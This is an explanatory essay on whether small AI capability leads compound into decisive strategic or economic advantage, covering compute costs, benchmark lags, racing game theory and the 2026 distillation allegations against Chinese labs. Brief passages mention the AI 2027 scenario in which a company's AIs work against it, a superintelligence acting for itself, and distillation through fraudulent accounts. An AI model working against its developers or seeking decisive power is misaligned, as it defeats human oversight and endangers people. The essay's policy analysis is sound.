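# Whether Small Gaps in AI Capability Compound into Military or Market Dominance

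## What a capability gap is and how it could matter

A capability gap is the difference in what two artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, tend to be months apart. Economists and security analysts disagree about how much this gap matters. Some expect a small lead to compound until nobody can catch the leader. Others expect rivals to catch up by copying and investing, as they have with earlier technologies. A third group thinks the lead matters less than how well a country, an army or a company uses the models it has.

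### Training a model and running it

The models at issue are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. Each is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets these strengths, called weights, and the finished model is stored as a very large file of numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises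 bad ones.

Inference means running that finished model. When someone asks a question or assigns a task, chips compute the response from the weights. Every use takes computing power (or "compute"), and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more than models that answer straight away.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and even that looks low once failed experiments are included. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and basic research.

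The developer spends that money whether the model ends up with one user or a billion. Spread over a billion users, roughly the number OpenAI now serves, $5 billion comes to $5 each, while a rival with ten million users would need $500 from each to cover it. Inference costs rise with use, and they are also substantial. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic's compute of all kinds cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

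A follower may have a smaller one-off cost than the leader. If the leader spends most of its money finding out what works, a competitor that learns the results can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that skips experiments should put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share was about 23%, compared with about 10% at OpenAI, but Z.ai's was only about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

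Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies some of its abilities. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it can bring a follower closer to the frontier but cannot advance the frontier on its own.

The cheapest route is to download someone else's open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone who does this avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in the think tank's July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too large for an ordinary desktop computer and has to run on advanced chips in a data centre. Moonshot charges customers $3 per million tokens (words or pieces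 of words) to run it, which is more than some versions of the American flagship models cost.

### Rivals at the frontier, and everyone else

People use "the gap" to mean two different things. The first is the distance between rivals at the frontier, such as two companies, or the United States and China. The second is the distance between frontier models (the most capable in existence, released or not) and generally available models, which anyone can rent or download.

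The gap between rival developers can be small even when the gap between a developer's best model and what outsiders can use is large. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each had a system that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, so the two were about level on that test. But OpenAI's system was an experimental model that it had not released, so anyone outside the company who wanted to use it was still a considerable distance from the frontier.

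The gap between rival developers and the gap between the frontier and what is generally available can even move in opposite directions. If the leading companies all start holding back new models for an extra six months, the gap between rivals stays the same while the public falls further behind. If one company pulls well ahead and sells its best model to everyone the day it is ready, its rivals' own models are further behind, but the public, including those rivals, can use the best model there is. Someone who worries about the balance between Washington and Beijing will care most about the gap between rivals. For a small country with no frontier developer, a hospital or a criminal gang, the gap between the frontier and what is generally available matters most.

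The two are easy to confuse partly because most Chinese models are open-weight, so one comparison seems to cover both. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier of publicly released models. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, and found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. But closed models that any customer can rent are also generally available, so this figure measures the lag in models people can own a copy of, and is little help in judging the lag in models they can use. Neither comparison covers models that companies run only internally, about which outsiders know little. The time developers hold those models back adds to the public's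 lag behind the true frontier.

### Points and months

A lag in months sounds like a direct measurement. It is a conversion from a score, and the conversion rate changes.

The score is hard to construct because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, become outdated within years or even months. Once every good model gets nearly everything right, a test no longer distinguishes between them, so new models are given different tests from old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many benchmarks to place the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one numerical scale. This is possible because some models have taken more than one test, just as a teacher could compare two classes that sat different exams if enough pupils had sat both.

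The meaning of a point depends on the scale. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds that a model will solve a given task. A model with even odds (a 50% chance) would rise to 75%, while one that already solves the task 90% of the time would rise only to about 96%. A user would notice the same 200-point gap far more in the first case.

Summarizing a model's many abilities in one number is a simplification, but it is less crude than it may seem, because frontier models that improved at mathematics have tended to improve at coding and writing at the same time. There are exceptions, and a model that is ahead overall can still be behind on a particular job.

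To turn points into months, one asks how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. As a rule of thumb:

lag in months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points the frontier gains per year)

A follower's lag in months depends on its gap in capability divided by the frontier's rate of progress, and that rate has risen considerably. On its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower that is 7 points behind has a lag of 14 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one, although it has not come any closer in ability. If a follower instead stays exactly six months behind while the frontier speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, its deficit grows from 3 points to 7.

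Converting between points and months is less exact with real figures. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, 8 points should equal a lag of nearly seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier had recently been moving faster than its trend, but scores also jump when new models are released, which makes averages over a few months imprecise.

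### What a gap can do over time

A gap can grow, persist or shrink. Revenue or economic output shows this more clearly than a capability index, because it has a true zero. The zero on an index is arbitrary, so "10% more capable" has no clear meaning. In this example, the leader starts with 110 units and the follower with 100, a 10% lead. The follower grows by 20% a year in all three cases, and only the leader's growth rate differs between them.

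| Leader's growth per year | Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (faster) | 10% | 19% | 64% | 145% |
| 20% (equal) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% (slower) | 10% | 5% | 11% behind | 28% behind |

When two sides grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio and the lag between them stay constant, but the absolute difference grows. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the example that if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large. In the table's example, the lag stays at a little over six months while the absolute difference grows from 10 units to about 62 in ten years, which could matter a lot if the units are, say, warships.

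In the top row the leader grows faster, but the table doesn't show why. The leader might have cheaper electricity, or a government that spends more. A gap compounds only when it grows because being ahead makes the leader progress faster than the follower, as when a company's better model helps its researchers build the next one sooner. The distinction matters in practice because a follower can buy more electricity but, by definition, can't gain an advantage that comes from being ahead while it is still behind.

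In the bottom row, the follower catches up with the leader after about 27 months and then pulls ahead. That is possible, but a follower that grows quickly by copying will probably slow down as it runs out of things to copy, and end up roughly level with the leader.

A gap may also matter without growing if there is a threshold just ahead. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as developers put in more resources, and a slight lead brings a slight benefit. In the other, it improves abruptly, and this possibility lies behind the fear that whoever is first by a small margin gains a decisive advantage. The paper illustrates an abrupt effect with planning depth. Suppose a military trap is visible only to someone who looks at least eight moves ahead. It works against an opponent who sees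 seven moves ahead but fails against one who sees nine, so a small difference in foresight can decide the outcome. If both opponents see about twenty moves ahead, the same small difference is worthless, at least for that trap.

### What a lead might turn into

The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition and stay ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in 2014, set the standard at "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

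*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, introduced an economic counterpart. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Better models can drive this feedback, but so can profits from wide use, which pay for more chips. An essay version of the study therefore concludes that a follower could match the leader's models and still lose ground.

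The comparable idea within a single industry is the winner-take-most market, where the best or largest seller gets most of the revenue even if its rivals are nearly as good. In such a market, a model that was 2% better than the runner-up might earn ten times as much.

Economists call a good non-rivalrous if one party can use it without leaving less for others. A model's weights are non-rivalrous because copying them takes nothing away from the original, but inference is not, because a chip that is busy with one customer's request cannot serve another's.

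A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can refuse any customer. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that power because nobody can recall the copies.

Two developers or two countries may have models that are a few benchmark points or a few months apart. When does a gap that small become a large and lasting difference in power or revenue?

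## The view that small leads compound

People who hold this view argue that a small gap becomes decisive once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Progress could then be so fast that a rival a few months behind would have no time to catch up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out this argument long before any AI system could do research, and later versions follow its outline.

### When months are enough

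Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In his account, the answer depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, where it far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and none will have an overwhelming lead.

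Bostrom estimated the usual lag between competitors from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both pursued in the Cold War. The shortest lag was one month, for putting a person in space. The Soviet fission bomb came 49 months after the American one, and the longest lag was 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

It is hardest to predict whether a small lead will be decisive when takeoff lasts about a year. Suppose AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival permanently. The rival is never more than six months behind, and would also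 reach superintelligence if left alone. It loses because AI improves so quickly after the crossover that a six-month lag leaves it with a much weaker system. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap between them widens when the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

How fast the last stretch is depends on a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

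Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work on itself, its ability grows exponentially, and the ratio of ability between two projects six months apart stays the same. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, the ratio grows. In Bostrom's illustration of that case, ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, doubles again in the next 7.5 months, and rises a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. On those equations, a project with a six-month lead is 26% more capable than its rival when it reaches the crossover, 2.3 times as capable 12 months after the crossover, and about eight times as capable 17 months after it.

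Bostrom offered these curves only as illustrations, because nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave near human level. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the rest of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. That seems right, and it means most of the disagreement about small leads is about how fast AI capability will change.

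### From rival projects to rival countries

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang later applied the argument to states. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if all this labour sped up AI development only tenfold, they pointed out, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

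*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same multiplier in a detailed fictional scenario. A leading American company, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, hands most of its research to AIs and progresses ten times as fast. At that rate, six months of research is worth five years at the old pace, longer than the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb. The company then finds evidence that its AIs are working against it, while China is only a few months behind, and the scenario has one ending in which the company slows down and another in which it keeps racing. *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast and not as a recommendation, but a scenario of this kind can only show that the steps are consistent with each other, not how likely they are.

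Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of advantage a state might gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape that too, perhaps because AI had given it a way to locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down the missiles. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts without qualification that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

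Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a more gradual process, a continuing contest with no finish line in which a lead brings many smaller advantages. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. A big advance that American companies released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the models that the policy would protect.

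The lead these advocates report today is shorter and doesn't seem to be growing. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put it at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He added that it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview the same month, Chris McGuire estimated six to eight months and said China was not falling further behind.

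McGuire thinks China keeps up by relying on American technology. Distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chinese companies still need advanced chips, almost all of them American, for the rest and for serving customers. He therefore wants Washington to cut off their access to American computing power. If he and Chhabra are right, the lead would grow once China lost access to American technology. But the recent record can't show whether they are right, because the gap would look the same if that access were offsetting a compounding lead or if the lead didn't compound at all.

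### Five ways a lead could feed itself

Most of the argument rests on AI research. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and the leader can use that model before anyone else. Companies already use their models to speed up research, and they can keep a new one to themselves for months. The key premise is that AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. If that is false, the leader gets a burst of progress that soon fades, and the follower gets the same burst a few months later.

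Revenue could also widen a lead, because the company with the best model earns more, buys more chips and trains a better model still. Anthropic claims that the advantage in chips then multiplies, because more chips allow more experiments, which turn up more efficient algorithms, and these help whoever has the most chips the most. A method that doubles the output of every chip has the same effect as adding ten million chips for a company that has ten million, but only one million for a company that has one million. However, if both companies learn the method, the ratio of their computing power stays at ten to one, so this advantage compounds only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret.

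The chain from revenue to chips also assumes that a follower can't get the money or the chips some other way. That looks doubtful among American companies, since investors can fund a company that is behind. In China's case, export controls are much of what limits access to chips. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and computing power as the resources that matter and said that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A gap that widens because of a trade restriction is not compounding, and a government could stop the widening by lifting the restriction.

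Talent is a weaker channel. Anthropic expects the best scientists to keep moving to wherever the frontier is, which would speed up progress there. This matters only as long as human researchers are scarce and hard to replace. The better AI gets at research, the less a country gains by attracting another hundred researchers, so the talent channel weakens as the research channel becomes more important. People who change jobs also take ideas with them, and Anthropic describes the talent in China's labs as world-class.

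A company with more users also sees more of its model's mistakes, and can train on them to build a model that attracts still more users. Anthropic's essay doesn't use this argument, and it lists plentiful data among China's strengths. The argument depends on the extra data containing something a smaller rival's data does not. That is plausible for rare and specialised tasks, but for common ones, ten million users will probably run into nearly all the mistakes that a billion would.

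The last channel is a weapon or a way into a rival's computers that works only until the rival has it too. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the company argues, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This channel depends on whether the leader gets something permanent out of temporary access. Defenders with the same model can fix the vulnerabilities quickly. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

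Pruet and colleagues describe AI as "spiky" when it has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. If AI remains spiky, a country could be decisively ahead in one kind of attack while roughly level in everything else.

### To race or to hold back

Even if small leads do compound, it doesn't follow that each country should race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing contains several premises that need separate arguments, and the first is only that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Whether racing is wise also depends on what the rival does and how dangerous the race is.

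Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this as a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the game, one of two countries will develop AGI first. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop it at a normal pace or to race, which is faster but leaves less effort for reducing risk.

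The first country receives a payoff A. The second can still adopt the technology, so it receives a payoff B. If both race or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country races, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

A country that races while its rival is careful therefore adds (0.5 − x) × (A − B) to its expected payoff and loses c from the added danger. If coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and x is 25%, the gain from racing is 0.25 × 80 = 20, before subtracting c. The table gives one country's expected payoff when c is 10 and when it is 30.

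| Your choice | Cost 10, rival careful | Cost 10, rival races | Cost 30, rival careful | Cost 30, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the danger lowers each country's score by 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries race and end up with 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the danger lowers each score by 30, racing is better only if the rival also races. This makes it a coordination game, in which both countries can remain careful if each trusts the other to do so. However large the danger is, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because a careful country would bear the danger anyway and have a worse chance of coming first.

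The belief that leads compound widens the gap between A and B, which pushes the game towards the prisoner's dilemma. But the fast takeoff that makes first place valuable may also make racing more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country which started fully automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control of it. Abraham and colleagues treat the value of winning and the danger as independent, and list this among the assumptions that could change the result. If both grow together, a government can't tell which game it is in just from believing that leads compound.

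In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries collect ordinary returns from AI. With the numbers above, the danger set at 10, and a 10% chance of AGI per round, mutual caution holds if a country's ordinary returns are at least 1.1 per round higher when it is careful than when it races alone. At a 50% chance per round, the difference has to be at least 10. So restraint is much harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close, which is when people who fear a fast takeoff would most want it.

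Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a way to verify what the other side is doing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan that builds on this idea, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would make superintelligence take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. In Bostrom's terms, that would turn a medium takeoff, in which a lead of a few months might be decisive, into a slow one, in which such a lead probably wouldn't be.

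Anthropic prefers a large American lead, arguing that a close race discourages safety work and that China has more reason to negotiate when it is far behind. The RAND game assumes equal rivals, but its math partly supports this view. If one country is almost certain to come first at any speed, racing hardly changes the odds, so neither side gains much from it. But the game leaves out sabotage, the obvious move for a country that can't win by racing.

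### Being ahead and being able to act on it

Even a country that is well ahead may be unable to use its lead. It has to know that it leads, although outsiders may never have seen its rival's best model. It has to trust its own AI in an operation it can't rehearse at full scale. And it has to succeed before the rival responds.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent that Bostrom discusses. It lasted 49 months and did not give the United States control of the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Stalin refused. Bostrom accepts that conquest would have done almost unthinkable moral, economic and human harm. Conquest might also have failed. One participant in Grace's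 reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it.

The follower's response is an even bigger problem. Pruet and colleagues point out that a country that is permanently behind has little reason to attack if AI brings its benefits gradually. But if AI is about to give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking first may be the follower's least bad option. So the follower has the strongest reason to attack when a small lead would be decisive and the leader hasn't yet used it.

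Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on the view that small leads compound. They expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival a strategic monopoly, first by spying and tampering with training, then by openly attacking data centres or their power supplies. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and other states could sabotage it during construction. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and conclude that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be more likely to provoke an attack than to win a monopoly.

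Bostrom replies that the advantage in the nuclear precedent was too small. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to strike first. A superintelligent AI acting for itself might also lack the caution, moral scruples and internal rivalries that restrain human governments. Kokotajlo defended the idea in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) against the objection that the leader would need a greater ability to innovate than the rest of the world combined. He answered that a superintelligence would have that ability after an intelligence explosion.

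These replies apply to a leader that has already reached superintelligence. They don't explain how a country six months ahead gets through the dangerous period before that, when its rival can see what is coming and still has hackers and working missiles. To get through that period, the leader needs either secrecy or a takeoff too fast for anyone to react to.

Anthropic avoids the difficulty by assuming that a lead achieves less. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, the United States uses its advantage to attract allies, deter aggression and gain leverage in negotiations with Beijing, without ever launching a strike. A lead of one or two years could more plausibly achieve this, but it falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage because China could still refuse American terms.

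## The view that leads erode

People who hold this view accept that being first brings an advantage, but expect it to fade within months. The leader pays for years of trial and error, and much of what it learns soon reaches its rivals through published research, staff who change jobs, theft and copying. Cheaper computing also helps rivals catch up. Some of the evidence comes from companies on the other side of the argument, such as Anthropic, which wants the United States to lock in its lead and has published detailed accounts of how rivals copy its models.

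### One level ahead or fifteen

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophy paper, describes AI progress as a staircase of capability levels, with today's frontier at level 1. The case for racing seems to assume that at some level, N, an AI system gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, including a rival at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. A level-30 system might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29. In that case, the leader has to get many levels ahead rather than just reach a certain level first, and its rivals can catch up while it tries.

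But if the leader climbs one level every two months, a rival six months behind is three levels lower. At ten times that pace, as in *AI 2027*, the same lag is 30 levels. So the staircase doesn't by itself defeat the argument for compounding.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that nobody gains a decisive advantage from a system they don't control. That is a good reason not to want such a lead, but it doesn't show that the lead would erode.

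They also express their doubts about a decisive advantage in a game like RAND's. In the standard case for racing, a country scores 4 if it races alone and 3 if nobody races. They lower the 4 to 3, so a country no longer gains by racing when its rival doesn't. It still does better to race if its rival races, scoring 1 instead of 0. These scores only rank the outcomes and don't measure how likely a decisive advantage is.

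### Ten times the computing power

The best-known evidence for erosion is that China has stayed close with far fewer resources. Abiri (2025) cites this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to criticize governments that drop safety rules to stay ahead, a policy that makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

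These figures are old, and MMLU was already becoming too easy to distinguish between good models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a more recent gap of 2.7% on Arena, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The lead has stayed small but is no longer shrinking on that measure.

The effect of the extra computing power is harder to determine, because the tenfold figure covers all AI hardware in each country, and much of it serves customers instead of training models. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if the two countries had equal resources, or whether China would be ahead. The evidence does show that a very large advantage in resources hasn't produced a very large gap between models.

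### How followers catch up

Followers can catch up most easily through published research, where they can learn which of many ideas worked. They can also study released models and build on them. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. A leader can make its work harder to copy by publishing less, but it then loses the improvements outside researchers would have made.

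Staff are harder to control. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within the past year, and an estimate that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Contracts can forbid an engineer to take documents or disclose particular secrets, but she will still remember that a certain method failed after three months of work, and knowing that may save her next employer the same three months.

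Followers also benefit as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Matching GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and about $450,000 two years later. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to match today's frontier in two years, without spending more or stealing anything. American estimates put China's lag at well under a year, and falling costs can't fully explain so short a lag unless Chinese budgets have also grown quickly. The leader can also use the cheaper methods to get further ahead.

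Abiri's main example is DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 with a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which fall under American export restrictions. The comparison makes DeepSeek's cost advantage look larger than it was because, as Abiri acknowledges, the $6 million leaves out most of its development spending. Chinese companies have also got around the chip controls by stockpiling chips and renting computing power through the cloud.

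Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to catch up, because the thief gets the leader's model itself, possibly before its release. This closes even a large gap in one step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level security scale, on which a company at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think it very unlikely that any quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. The thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and the stolen copy becomes outdated when the leader builds its next model.

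Leaks have already happened on a smaller scale. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread online in March 2023, and other developers soon built on them. The same year, an intruder at OpenAI got hold of internal details about its AI development.

### What distillation copies

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The follower collects many prompts for the skills it wants, such as coding, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher writes out. It then discards the bad answers, sometimes using the teacher to grade them, and trains the student to reproduce the good ones.

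The student learns to behave like the teacher on the training prompts and similar ones. The follower doesn't get the teacher's weights or original training data, or learn how the leader built the teacher. It therefore gets a better model but not the ability to build the leader's next one. Safeguards against misuse don't transfer either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

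Distillation costs less than discovery because the follower pays only for answers that work. If a model in training solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, its developer pays for a thousand attempts to get one success that the model can learn from. Once the model solves such problems reliably, a follower can get the same solution for the price of one answer. The follower also doesn't pay for the leader's failed experiments.

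Distillation still needs a reasonably good student model and chips to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, that progress doesn't prove that Chinese companies can get around the controls through innovation.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

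### The 2026 allegations

According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation attacks. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it named seven Chinese companies and gave much higher figures.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
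|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

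The US government made similar accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "core" of six companies' development strategy and said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

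DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed reported on them. In June, Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic made accusations against Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the report carried by Euronext.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation and short summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that after the September advisory the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Beijing has also accused American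 companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some independent researchers also thought the claim about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic published far more detail in September, but outsiders can't check its account records, and it has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. Still, OpenAI and Google also reported attacks, and distillation probably took place on a large scale.

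How much distillation helped is much less certain. The table counts exchanges, not improvements in the models, and some of the increase may come from better detection. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much the wider Chinese industry relies on the practice.

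The only estimate of distillation's total effect comes from Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, whose figures imply that it has cut the American lead in half. Elbaum notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15%. He thinks Chinese companies therefore have too little for the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities themselves, and concludes that distillation very likely explains a significant part of their progress. That is plausible, but more efficient algorithms and published research also reduce the trial and error a follower needs, and Elbaum can't separate their effects from distillation's by elimination alone.

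### Catching up without overtaking

Copying alone can't take a follower past the leader. If distillation explains most of China's progress, the gap should shrink to roughly the time it takes to copy a model and then stay there. The American lead would be small, but it could last as long as American companies kept discovering things first.

People who expect leads to erode don't need the follower to win, only to stay close enough that the leader can't dominate it. Copying can also be fast. During MiniMax's alleged campaign to collect answers from Anthropic's models, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. After collecting answers, though, the follower still has to train and test its own model.

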